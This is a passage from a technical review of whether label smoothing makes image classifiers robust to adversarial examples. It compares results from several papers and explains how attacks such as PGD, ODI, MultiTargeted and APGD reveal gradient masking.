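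*Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence. It tested networks trained on labels smoothed to α of about 0.56 with feature scattering, a form of adversarial training. The same 100-step attack was run with cross-entropy and with the difference-of-logits ratio, which is the margin loss divided by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. Switching from cross-entropy to the ratio lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 48.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 44.8% to 3.0% on CIFAR-100. The averaging account predicts the much larger drop on CIFAR-100, since the nearest class there competes with 98 other wrong classes. On SVHN, a ten-class set of house-number digits, accuracy fell only from 24.5% to 20.2%.

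### Why a margin-loss attack can fail too

A margin-loss attack avoids the averaging because it follows only the highest-scoring wrong class at each step. Fu and colleagues tried this on their network trained with α = 0.9 and no adversarial examples. Accuracy was 74.83% under 20-step PGD with cross-entropy and 74.10% with the margin loss, so averaging is not the whole problem.

The failure of the margin-loss attack also shows that smoothing did more than rescale the logits. An ordinary network kept no accuracy under the PGD attack, and dividing its logits by a constant would not change any signed step of a margin-loss attack. Smoothing must therefore have changed how the logits vary between points around the image. Changing the attack's objective, which defeated defensive distillation, does not solve this problem.

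One possible reason for the similar results is that the two losses lead to nearly the same steps. In the simplified model of smoothed training described earlier, the ten logits add up to zero. If they also do so around the image, the nine wrong-class gradients add up to −∇z(t), and the equally weighted average in the cross-entropy gradient reduces to

0.09 × [−∇z(t) − 9∇z(t)] = −0.9 ∇z(t).

The attack then only lowers the true class's logit. If the nine wrong-class logits also stay equal to one another near the image, each has the gradient −∇z(t)/9, and the margin loss has the gradient −(10/9)∇z(t). The two attacks' gradients have identical signs, so both attacks take the same step. Real logits will meet these conditions only roughly, and Fu and colleagues did not report the directions of their attacks, so this remains a conjecture. Because the wrong-class logits are so close together, small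 differences also determine which one the margin loss uses, and this may change from step to step.

An attack can fail because it lowers the true class's logit when raising another class's logit would have worked. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two classes and a single input number x, which starts at 0 and which the attacker may move by up to 2 either way. Moving right lowers the true class's logit quickly, while moving left raises the wrong class's logit, but more slowly at first. The steeper slope dominates the gradient of the margin loss, so the attack goes right and ends at x = 2, where the prediction is still correct, although the model would have misclassified the input at x = −2.

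Ma and colleagues measured this imbalance in image classifiers. Using only the pixels where the two parts of the margin loss pull in opposite directions, they computed the ratio of the total pull where the true class's logit dominates to the total where the wrong class's does. Several adversarially trained networks had much higher ratios than an ordinary network or one trained with standard adversarial training. On these networks, a 20-step PGD attack that only raised the highest wrong-class logit succeeded more often than one that used the full margin loss. Attacks that used cross-entropy had almost the same success rate as attacks that only lowered the true class's logit, as the calculation above would suggest. For one image they plotted, the margin loss stayed flat in the direction that lowered the true logit and rose steeply in the opposite direction.

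Ma and colleagues say label smoothing is a major cause of imbalanced gradients. Fu and colleagues object that Ma's group does not explain how smoothing produces them, and think imbalance is too simple to explain everything Fu's group observed. The measured networks were also trained on adversarial examples, so the results may not fully apply to smoothing alone.

### Flat near the images, steep further away

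Naseer and colleagues suggest that smoothing flattens the loss only in a small neighbourhood of the training images, and that the gradients inside this region do not lead to the adversarial examples beyond it. This fits the clustering described earlier, since the logits hardly vary among the cats but still have to cross somewhere between the cats and the dogs.

Their mathematical argument is less convincing than the picture. They claim that the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is smaller with smoothed labels than with one-hot labels. That derivative is the predicted probability minus the probability the label assigns to the class. Smoothing lowers the label's probability for the true class, which makes that derivative larger, so the claim is wrong as stated, although it holds for the other classes. The derivatives are often smaller in absolute size, but training uses them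 to adjust the weights, and they don't determine how steeply the trained network's logits change with the pixels.

Their experiments support this explanation better. They trained networks on single-step adversarial examples that started from large random shifts of the image. Without smoothing, 20-step PGD reduced one such network's accuracy to zero. With smoothing at α = 0.83 and the same random shifts, accuracy under the same attack was about 75%. Only the labels differed, so smoothing was necessary for the apparent robustness. It was probably not sufficient, since the training also used adversarial examples.

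Naseer and colleagues then attacked a larger network of this kind using a surrogate, a second network trained without smoothing. Their attack divides the target network's logits by their overall length, multiplies them class by class by the surrogate's logits, and computes the cross-entropy of the result. Another term pushes the target's logits towards the surrogate's and away from those for the original image. After 20 steps on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 74.5% under ordinary PGD, 68.4% with the margin loss and 34.7% with the surrogate. Rescaling can't explain why the surrogate attack was stronger than the margin-loss attack, which is already unaffected by the scale of the logits. The surrogate probably supplied a better direction than the network's own gradients did.

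Fu and colleagues illustrate a similar idea with a one-dimensional example, in which the image is a single number x. For each network, they draw the logits of the correct class and a wrong class as two curves, and the prediction changes where the curves cross. In their drawing, the smoothed and unsmoothed curves reach their highest and lowest values at about the same places, but the smoothed curves cover a smaller range and cross at points that are further apart. The attacker moves in the direction that lowers the correct logit, which here is towards x − ε. The smoothed curves do not cross between x and x − ε, so the attack fails.

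The example assumes what it needs to explain, because shrinking both curves by the same factor would not move the points where they cross. Fu and colleagues present the positions of the highest and lowest values as an empirical observation, but they report no measurements of the distance between crossings. They concede in their discussion that they have not established why smoothing has these effects.

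The drawing also fits two different situations. If the curves don't cross within the budget on either side of x, the network is robust for that input. If they cross on the side the attacker didn't try, the attack went the wrong way. An attacker could check both sides if the input were a single number, but with 3,072 pixel values there are far too many directions to try them all.

### Have the boundaries moved?

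Goibert and Dohmatob argue that the robustness is real. They say smoothing penalises both overconfident correct answers and very bad mistakes more heavily, so training places the decision boundaries in regions with few images. The images end up further from the boundaries, much as in a support vector machine, a classifier designed to make the margin between two classes as wide as possible.

The part about bad mistakes does not hold for ordinary smoothing, which makes them cheaper, as the work on "error amplification" showed.

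Goibert and Dohmatob also studied a model small enough to solve, which they call the fading Gaussian example. There are two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input has d features. Feature j follows a bell curve with mean yμ_j and standard deviation σ_j, independently of the others. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w_j, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. An attacker who may change every feature by ε can reduce the correct class's lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so accuracy under attack is

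Ψ( (Σ w_j μ_j − ε Σ |w_j|) / √(Σ w_j² σ_j²) ),

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the exact accuracy against the best possible attack, since a linear classifier has no misleading gradients.

Without an attacker, the best weights are μ_j/σ_j². These are the weights of the Bayes classifier, which makes as few errors as possible. With an attacker, the best weights are proportional to

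sign(μ_j) · max(|μ_j| − ε, 0) / σ_j².

The robust classifier ignores any feature whose mean is no larger than the budget, because the attacker can cancel it out.

Goibert and Dohmatob chose means and standard deviations that shrink from one feature to the next, with μ_j = σ_j², so that the Bayes classifier weights every feature equally. With two features, the means are 1 and 0.25 and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. At ε = 0.2, the best weights under attack have a ratio of 4 to 1. Changing from equal weights to this ratio raises accuracy under attack from 77.6% to 79.0% and lowers clean accuracy from 86.8% to 85.4%. In this model, moving the boundary can provide real robustness with a small loss of clean accuracy.

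The next step is to show that smoothing leads to such weights. Goibert and Dohmatob ran experiments with 10 and 100 features, using a variant of smoothing that moves label mass to the class with the lowest logit. The resulting classifiers were more accurate under attack than the Bayes classifier, especially when α was small, so these results are hard to use as an explanation of heavy smoothing.

A more serious difficulty is that, in this model, with unlimited data and complete training, smoothing can change the length of the weight vector but not its direction, and only the direction determines the boundary. The loss for each input, smoothed or not, is a convex function of the correct class's lead, y Σ w_j x_j, and the leads follow a bell curve. For a given average lead, the expected loss is therefore lowest when the leads vary as little as possible, which happens when the weights are proportional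 to μ_j/σ_j², the Bayes weights. This agrees with the earlier result for penalised logits, because Fisher's linear discriminant has the same direction for these data. The different weights in the experiments must have come from something else, such as a limited number of examples or training that stopped early.

The model also assumes independent features, two classes and a straight boundary, so smoothing could still move the curved boundaries of a deep network. But most adversarial examples made on an ordinary network succeeded against the network that Fu and colleagues trained, and they should have failed if its boundaries had moved well away from the images.

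## White-box results for smoothing alone

Summers and Dinneen, and Fu and colleagues, each ran several attacks on networks trained with heavy label smoothing and no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, both smoothed networks rivalled or beat adversarially trained ones under some common attacks, but lost nearly all of that robustness under stronger attacks. Their lowest robust accuracies were 7.2% and 0.15%.

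### From one step to a thousand

Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They don't state the smoothing factor behind their tables, but it was probably α = 0.83, the value for which they plotted the logits. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.03 of the brightness range, just under 8/255. Each PGD step moved a pixel by 0.0078, about a quarter of that limit, regardless of the number of steps.

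| Attack | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.1% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 0.0% | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.0% | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 34.4% | 45.3% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 0.0% | 7.2% | 45.2% |
| SPSA (no gradients) | 0.0% | 8.9% | 45.4% |

*Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The SPSA figures come from a sample of 1,000 test images.*

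Against attacks of up to 10 steps, smoothing appears to compare well with adversarial training. The smoothed network was more accurate than the adversarially trained one under FGSM and about four points less accurate under 10-step PGD. Smoothing also caused almost no loss of clean accuracy and required far less computation.

The FGSM result is weak evidence for heavy smoothing in particular, because very light smoothing (α = 0.011) produced about two thirds of the gain, raising accuracy to 38.3%.

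Accuracy on the smoothed network was still falling at 20 steps, while accuracy on the adversarially trained network had nearly levelled off. At 1,000 steps, with the same step size and budget, the smoothed network dropped to 7.2% and the adversarially trained network lost a tenth of a point. Each step was a quarter of the budget, so 20 steps were enough to move a pixel across its permitted range and back. The shorter attack could therefore reach the adversarial examples but had not yet moved in the right direction.

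SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) does not use the network's gradients. The attacker shifts the image slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compares the two losses, and averages many such comparisons to estimate which way the loss rises. Summers and Dinneen estimated that this would take about 90 hours for the full test set, so they used a tenth of it. Because SPSA compares the loss at separate points, it can detect a trend that the exact gradient at a single point misses. The smoothed network's accuracy under SPSA was 8.9%, which is within sampling error of the result from 1,000 PGD steps.

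Summers and Dinneen conclude that smoothing gives "only a mild amount of worst-case adversarial robustness" but makes adversarial examples much harder to search for. The second claim is well supported, but the first is less certain because 7.2% and 8.9% are upper bounds, and the images that survive a long PGD attack may not be the same ones that survive SPSA.

### CIFAR-100 and SVHN

Smoothing failed without any special attack on the study's two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Summers and Dinneen kept the same network and budget for CIFAR-100, but used an 8-layer ResNet, a budget of 12/255 and steps of 3/255 for SVHN.

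| Attack | CIFAR-100, smoothing | CIFAR-100, adversarial training | SVHN, smoothing | SVHN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.5% | 26.2% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 2.3% | 27.2% | 15.1% | 47.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.9% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 39.6% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 23.6% | 1.3% | 38.0% |

*Robust accuracy on the other two datasets of Summers and Dinneen.*

On SVHN, the two defences perform about equally well under FGSM but differ by almost 37 points after 20 PGD steps, a gap that testing with FGSM alone would have missed.

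Summers and Dinneen remark that smoothing "completely fails" on CIFAR-100 and take this as a reason to test defences on several datasets. They describe the pattern on SVHN as very similar to that on the other datasets, but for smoothing, the SVHN result is far closer to CIFAR-100 than to CIFAR-10. SVHN has only ten classes, so a large number of classes can't be the only cause of a collapse. The larger budget and the shallower network may both have contributed, but the study changed them along with the dataset, so their effects can't be separated.

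### Choosing α by one attack's failures

Fu and colleagues worked with a much larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255. They trained networks with different smoothing factors α and attacked each with 20-step PGD, using a step size of ε/10. Accuracy under attack became substantial once α passed 0.3, peaked at about 75% at α = 0.9, and fell beyond that. They used α = 0.9 for all their later experiments.

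They call this pattern logical because smoothing narrows the logits. Narrower logits might explain the rise, but not the fall above 0.9, since the logits keep narrowing there. The fall probably happens because the labels become too nearly uniform for the network to learn from.

A value of α selected this way may score well because it moves the boundaries away from the images or because it misleads this particular attack, and the sweep doesn't show which. Fu and colleagues did not repeat the sweep with a stronger attack, so α = 0.9 is the setting at which 20-step PGD is least successful, but it may not be the most robust.

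### Finer steps did less damage

The chosen network then faced eight attacks, all with the same budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Restarts | Steps | Objective | Smoothing, α = 0.9 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 1 | cross-entropy | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD | none | 10 of ε/5 | cross-entropy | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD | none | 20 of ε/10 | cross-entropy | 74.83% | 51.24% |
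| PGD | none | 40 of ε/20 | cross-entropy | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| PGD | none | 20 of ε/10 | margin loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| MultiTargeted | 18 | 20 of ε/10 | margin against one chosen class | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| APGD-CE | 1 | 100, adjusted automatically | cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| ODI | 20 | 20 of ε/10 | margin loss | 0.15% | 49.13% |

*Robust accuracy of two WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10, as measured by Fu and colleagues.*

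For the adversarially trained network, accuracy falls steadily over the first four rows, as it should when the search improves. The smoothed network's results are out of order. One FGSM step did more damage than 20 PGD steps, and 10 PGD steps did more than either.

Yet the 20-step attack could have produced any image that FGSM did. For at least 7.7% of the test images, it failed to find an adversarial example even though FGSM had found one, which is a sign of gradient masking. Following the gradient more closely made the attack worse, so the gradients near the original images must often have pointed in the wrong direction.

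All three PGD attacks with cross-entropy could move a pixel by the same total distance, 2ε, but they divided it into steps of different sizes. Fu and colleagues suggest that a larger step helps an attack escape a locally wrong direction. Summers and Dinneen kept the step size fixed, so more steps also allowed more total movement. Their 20-step attack could move a pixel by about five times the budget, and their 1,000-step attack by 260 times. This probably explains why more steps steadily lowered accuracy in their study but not in Fu and colleagues'. It also means that their results came in the normal order, with PGD lowering accuracy more than FGSM, so they had no sign from that comparison that most of the measured robustness would disappear.

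A year before Fu and colleagues, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) had criticised this kind of default in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. They found that signed cross-entropy steps of a constant size, typically about ε/10, were suboptimal on every dataset and network they tested. They start instead with the margin loss and Adam, an optimiser that adapts each pixel's step to its recent gradients. They set the step size to 0.1 and cut it tenfold halfway through the attack and again at three quarters. On the scale from 0 to 255, 0.1 is about 25, or three times the usual budget, so the early steps can move a pixel across its whole permitted range.

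### MultiTargeted: one class at a time

The margin loss targets the highest-scoring wrong class, which the attacker may not be able to reach. The MultiTargeted attack instead chooses a wrong class at each restart and raises its logit relative to the true class's, regardless of the other logits. With 18 restarts and nine wrong classes, Fu and colleagues could try each class twice.

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the advantage of MultiTargeted with a linear classifier that has three classes and a single input number x. Class 0 is correct. Moving x to the right helps class 1, but not enough to overtake class 0 within the budget. Moving x to the left can change the prediction to class 2. Suppose an attack uses the margin loss and starts at a random point. If it starts to the right of x, class 1 is the leading wrong class, so the attack moves right to x + ε, where the prediction is still correct.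 If it starts to the left, it succeeds. Two restarts therefore succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted always succeeds because it targets class 2 in one of its two runs.

Ordinary PGD misses a small share of the possible adversarial examples for random linear classifiers. In a million trials with three classes, PGD with two restarts found 96.16% of them, and the rate fell to 92.39% when only one wrong class was reachable. Gowal and colleagues prove that, for any linear model, MultiTargeted always finds an adversarial example if one exists, provided it tries every class. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, and they built artificial cases in which ordinary PGD does better.

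A heavily smoothed network is a much worse case, because its nine wrong-class logits are nearly equal and the highest is a poor guide to which class the attacker can reach. The smoothed network's accuracy was 74.10% under the ordinary margin loss and 25.02% under MultiTargeted, so for about half the test images, directed runs found a class that the undirected run had missed. Some of that gain must come from having many runs instead of one, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of directing them.

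### APGD-CE: larger steps with the same objective

AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Fu and colleagues' "AA" column gives the result of only one of them, APGD-CE, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and shrinks them when progress stalls. Robust accuracy under the full set would have been the same or lower.

APGD-CE reduced accuracy to 6.86%, while the 20-step attack, which also uses cross-entropy, left it at 74.83%. Averaging over the nine wrong classes can therefore explain only part of the 20-step attack's failure, since it did not protect the network against an attack that took more and larger steps.

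APGD-CE also took fewer steps per image than MultiTargeted, which used 18 runs of 20 steps, and still reduced accuracy more. The amount of computation therefore does not explain why only some attacks succeeded.

### ODI: starting points with different outputs

Random restarts spread the starting points evenly over the permitted pixel changes, but the network's outputs may still differ little from one starting point to the next. Output Diversified Initialization (ODI), from *Diversity can be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020), addresses this. Before each run, the attacker gives the logits random weights and takes two steps that increase the weighted sum. One run might begin where the "ship" logit is unusually high and the "dog" logit unusually low, and the next where the "frog" logit is high. The attacker then runs ordinary PGD from that point.

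The paper compared attacks of equal length, counting ODI's two steps toward the total, and found that ODI improved the attack on every model. The improvement was larger on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on MNIST. The proposed reason is that variety in the pixels is less closely related to variety in the outputs when a network is more strongly non-linear.

That connection should be even looser for a heavily smoothed network, because the logits hardly vary very close to an image. ODI reduced accuracy to 0.15%, or about 15 images in 10,000. After its two preparatory steps, it used the margin loss with steps of ε/10, the same settings that had left 74.10% accuracy from a single random start, so small steps worked well once the attack had a better starting point.

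Fu and colleagues accordingly rank changing the starting point first among the remedies, enlarging the steps second and changing the objective last. The ranking is shaky because the attacks also differed in their numbers of runs and steps. Ma and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, but their networks were trained with adversarial examples as well as smoothed labels. On one of these networks, accuracy was 73.05% under PGD and 50.85% under ODI, with 100 steps and five restarts for both. In a separate test on 1,000 images, accuracy was still 70.70% under PGD with 100 random restarts and 400 steps. Variety in the starting points evidently mattered far more than their number.

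The ODI result also shows that nearly every test image has an adversarial version within 8/255 for this network. Smoothing may have moved the decision boundaries a little, as Goibert and Dohmatob believed, but not far enough to stop the attack. The adversarially trained network kept 49.13% accuracy under the same attack.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack in its original form

Many papers on defences report results for "the CW attack" when they have only put Carlini and Wagner's margin loss into PGD. That is the version that left 74.10% in the table above. Fu and colleagues also ran the attack closer to its original form, which minimises

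‖δ‖ + c · (margin objective at x + δ).

The first term keeps the perturbation δ small, the second pushes the image towards misclassification, and c sets the balance between them. The attack uses the full gradient, not just its sign. It also replaces each pixel with a function of an unrestricted variable, so brightness stays in range without clipping. Most importantly here, the search can start anywhere, including far outside the perturbation budget.

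They limited the perturbation's ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, to 140/255. A perturbation of that size spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 2.5/255. An attacker may instead concentrate it on fewer pixels, so these results are not directly comparable with those for a limit of 8/255 per pixel.

The attack left the smoothed network with 37.83% accuracy when it started from the original image, but only 8.49% when it started from a completely black image, with nothing else changed. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 43.14% from the original image and 42.12% from the black one.

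A black image probably works so well as a starting point because the network usually assigns it to a different class from the original image. The attack can then approach the original from the other side of a class boundary, without crossing the flat region around it. Ma and colleagues observed something similar with FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. FAB first finds a misclassified image without regard to the perturbation budget, then moves it closer to the original. Its early steps outside the budget reduced the imbalance between the gradients of the true and wrong classes.

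### An attack without signs or clipping

Fu and colleagues also designed an attack of their own, which applies the change of variable to the per-pixel budget. If a pixel may lie anywhere between x_min and x_max, they write it as

a = x_min + (x_max − x_min) · (tanh w + 1)/2.

The pixel stays within its limits for any value of w, so the attacker can use ordinary gradient descent on w. The search starts at w = 0, the middle of the permitted range. This is the pixel's original value unless that value is close to black or full brightness.

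The attack was run with step sizes from 0.01 to 0.1 at 500 steps, and with the number of steps ranging from 50 to 500. Larger steps made it much more successful against the smoothed network, whose accuracy kept falling as the number of steps increased. The two adversarially trained networks, one of which used a variant called TRADES, were less sensitive to step size, and their accuracy stabilised after fewer steps.

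Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that an attack's success depends mainly on the size and number of its steps. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Without the sign function, the distance moved at each step depends on the size of the gradient. If the smoothed network has smaller gradients because its logits cover a smaller range, the same nominal step size moves the image less, and the attack needs larger steps, or more of them, to move it as far. The comparison of PGD attacks with step sizes of ε/5 and ε/10 is better evidence about step size because those attacks use only the sign of the gradient.

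### The disagreement over CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, Fu and colleagues report 34.23% accuracy under PGD for a smoothed WideResNet-34-10, compared with 0.03% without smoothing. Summers and Dinneen measured 0.2% for their smoothed ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD. Neither study tested possible explanations for the difference.

The smoothing factor is one possible explanation, but neither paper states the factor used on CIFAR-100. If both kept the settings they favoured on CIFAR-10, the target logit gaps with 100 classes would be 2.49 for α = 0.9 and 3.50 for Summers and Dinneen's s = 0.75. With ten classes, α = 0.47 and α = 0.24 give the same gaps. In the CIFAR-10 sweep by Fu and colleagues, smoothing began to have a marked effect on PGD at about 0.3, which lies between these two values. This is suggestive, but it relies on assumed factors and on a CIFAR-10 threshold also applying to CIFAR-100.

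The attacks also differed. Summers and Dinneen took steps of about a quarter of the budget, while the standard 20-step attack of Fu and colleagues took steps of a tenth. Total distance alone can't explain the different results, since five of the larger steps cover less distance than 20 of the smaller ones and already reduced accuracy to 2.3%. But larger steps were more effective on CIFAR-10 even when the total distance was the same, and they may have been more effective here too.

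A third possible explanation is the difference between the networks. The WideResNet classified 80.5% of unmodified CIFAR-100 images correctly, while the ResNet-18 classified only 55.0% correctly. A network that fits new images poorly is less likely to give them the evenly spaced logits that seem to misdirect attacks.

The 34.23% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is still not evidence of real robustness. On CIFAR-10, stronger attacks reduced the same type of network's accuracy from about 75% to almost zero, and Fu and colleagues report no such attacks for CIFAR-100.

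### Later tests

Ma and colleagues came closest to a replication, training a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with and without a smoothing parameter of 0.5. Smoothing raised accuracy from 26.41% to 48.09% under FGSM and from zero to 10.86% under PGD. Their own attack, Margin Decomposition, reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 0.00%.

Margin Decomposition splits the margin loss into two terms, the highest wrong-class logit and the true-class logit. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the attack only raises the former or only lowers the latter, alternating between restarts. The remaining steps use the full margin loss. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and gradually shrinks to zero. Because the attack combines a change of objective with large steps and several starting points, its success on the smoothed network can't be attributed to any one of them.

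The same pair of networks adds to the evidence on imbalanced gradients, which had come mostly from adversarially trained models. Smoothing raised the imbalance ratio more in the network trained without adversarial examples than in the adversarially trained one. This supports the idea that smoothed labels can cause the imbalance without adversarial training.

Tests on datasets with many classes have used milder smoothing. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) trained three types of network, with α = 0.1 or no smoothing, to recognise people in two sets of face photographs, FaceScrub and CelebA, and attacked the networks with a budget of 8/255. On FaceScrub, smoothing lowered the success rate of FGSM from 97.36% to 59.21% for a ResNeXt-50 and by smaller amounts for the other two networks. On CelebA, it made almost no difference. Ten-step PGD succeeded on 100% of images for all six smoothed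 networks.

The paper nevertheless concludes that smoothing can make a network more robust, and some of its other results suggest this. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong identity, chosen at random, PGD succeeded on 83.58% of images for the smoothed ResNeXt-50 on FaceScrub and on 100% without smoothing. But smoothing did not reduce the attacker's success when any misclassification counted, which is the usual assumption in this literature. With so many classes, α = 0.1 also leaves a very wide target gap, so these networks do not test the effect of narrow logits.

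On ImageNet, *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared networks that differed only in whether they were trained with label smoothing. Smoothing raised measured robustness to adversarial attacks in most cases, with the largest gains for the MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions. For one such model, robustness under PGD rose from 0.2% to 8.3% at a budget of 2/255. PGD therefore still succeeded on more than nine in ten of the images that the smoothed model had classified correctly, even at a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

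## Transfer attacks and how to tell whether the model or the attack has failed

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one network, the source, and tries them on another, the target. Because the search for these examples doesn't use the target or its gradients, smoothing the target's labels can't disrupt it. Transfer attacks are therefore a useful test of whether a smoothed network is robust or merely hard to attack through its own gradients. The two main studies of heavy smoothing got opposite results from transfer attacks.

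### Two results that disagree

Summers and Dinneen call smoothing "fairly effective as a black-box defense". Their smoothed network was 66.7% accurate on adversarial examples made on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 26.8% for a second ordinary network. In a similar test, Fu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 8.15% and concluded that smoothing can't defend against such examples.

| | Summers and Dinneen | Fu and colleagues |
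|---|---|---|
| Networks | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
| Clean accuracy of the ordinary network | 87.4% | 95.44% |
| Budget | 0.03 (7.65/255) | 8/255 |
| Transfer attack | PGD, 10 steps of 0.0078 | PGD, number of steps not stated |
| Accuracy of an ordinary target | 26.8% | not tested |
| Accuracy of the smoothed target | 66.7% | 8.15% |
| Accuracy of an adversarially trained target | 69.8% | 85.15% |
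| Smoothed network under white-box PGD | 41.7% (10 steps) | 74.83% (20 steps) |

*Transfer attacks from an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, with white-box results for comparison.*

The budgets are almost identical and the smoothing factors were probably close (0.83 and 0.9), so the strength of the attack is a more likely cause. An undefended network still classified more than a quarter of the test images correctly under Summers and Dinneen's attack, while Fu and colleagues' attack did far more damage to a smoothed network. Summers and Dinneen note that a transfer attack works better when the source network is stronger and the two networks were trained in similar ways. Neither study varied the source's size or the number of attack steps used with an ordinary source, so the cause remains a guess.

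The table from Fu and colleagues has no ordinary target for comparison, so it can't show how much smoothing helped, if at all. It also lists 88.63% accuracy on the transferred PGD examples for a network trained with TRADES, almost four points above that network's accuracy on unmodified images, which suggests a mistake or a different set of test images. An error of that size would not change the conclusion about smoothing. The attack probably didn't use an unusually large budget either, because it lowered the other adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than two points.

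Summers and Dinneen also tried 1,000 steps, which lowered the smoothed network's accuracy from 67.3% to 60.8%. The 67.3% matches their result for a smoothed source, not the 66.7% for an ordinary one, so the longer attack probably used a second smoothed network as its source. If so, the 60.8% shows little about how well a strong attack from an ordinary source would work.

They suggest that smoothing resists transferred examples as it resists white-box attacks, by making the search harder. This could be true when the source network is smoothed, but not when it is ordinary, because the search then doesn't use the smoothed network. The smoothed target may instead have different weak points from the source. On CIFAR-100, the advantage of smoothing nearly disappeared. Against examples made on an ordinary network, the smoothed target had 37.0% accuracy and an ordinary target had 33.3%.

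Even on CIFAR-10, "black-box defense" is too broad a term. SPSA, the gradient-free attack described earlier, needs only the network's outputs, and it reduced the same smoothed network's accuracy to 8.9%. The smoothing therefore protected only against attackers who could neither see the weights nor query the network many times.

### Why a successful transfer reveals masking

A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, including using another network's gradients instead of the target's. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a sign of masked gradients. If a transferred example fools the target within the perturbation budget and the white-box attack found none, the white-box attack missed an example that was available to it.

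The smoothed network of Fu and colleagues has 74.83% accuracy under white-box PGD but 8.15% under the transfer attack, a gap of 66.7 points. If both attacks used the same budget and test images, white-box PGD failed to find an existing adversarial example for at least two thirds of the images. For the adversarially trained network, the white-box attack is stronger, as is normal, with accuracy of 51.24% under white-box PGD and 85.15% under transfer.

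A white-box attack can outperform a transfer attack and still overestimate a model's robustness. In Summers and Dinneen's study, transfer was weaker than 10-step white-box PGD, so comparing the two did not reveal a problem. But 1,000 white-box steps reduced accuracy to 7.2%, so the transfer attack had failed to find existing adversarial examples for at least 59% of the images. A transfer attack may fail only because the source model was a poor choice.

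In *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021) built a test for masked gradients that compares black-box and white-box attacks. They report that some false defences scored up to 32% lower on it than on earlier metrics.

### More steps and other step sizes

It makes sense to start with changes to the attack that take little compute or effort, then move on to more demanding ones. A large drop in accuracy at any stage shows that the earlier attacks had failed. If accuracy does not change, the tester has ruled out only one possible fault.

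The first change is to raise the number of steps from 20 to 100 and then to 1,000, keeping the step size fixed. If accuracy is still falling at 1,000 steps, the search has not finished. If it has levelled off, the attack may have found all it can, or it may be stuck. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few iterations, often at a loss well below the highest it could reach.

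The next setting to change is the step size. Croce and Hein used steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε in their comparisons. A step of 2ε can move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other, so it would normally be too coarse. It worked best mainly on networks with masked gradients, so a tester should treat its success as a warning that the gradients may be masked.

Auto-PGD (APGD), whose cross-entropy version is the APGD-CE mentioned earlier, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed checkpoints that get closer together. In a 100-step run, the first three are at steps 22, 41 and 57. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not cut there. After each cut, it resumes from the best point found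 so far.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The third change is to the attack's objective. Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the three highest logits in order, and z(t) is the true class's logit, then

DLR = −(z(t) − max z(i)) / (h₁ − h₃), with the maximum over the wrong classes.

Multiplying every logit by a positive constant c and adding a constant b does not change their order. The b cancels in each difference, which leaves

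−c(z(t) − max z(i)) / c(h₁ − h₃),

and the c cancels too. Suppose the true class has a logit of 5 and the next two classes have 2 and 1. The DLR is −3/4, or −0.75. Dividing all the logits by 20 gives −0.15/0.20, which is again −0.75, while the margin loss shrinks from −3 to −0.15.

This property fixes attacks that fail because of rounding, as attacks on defensive distillation did. Croce and Hein found the same fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. PGD became effective once they divided the logits by a constant. A heavily smoothed network has small logits, so rounding is unlikely to be why an attack on it fails.

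The DLR may still help on such a network because it gives the attack a different direction. While the true class leads, the weight of its gradient in the DLR is

−(h₂ − h₃) / (z(t) − h₃)².

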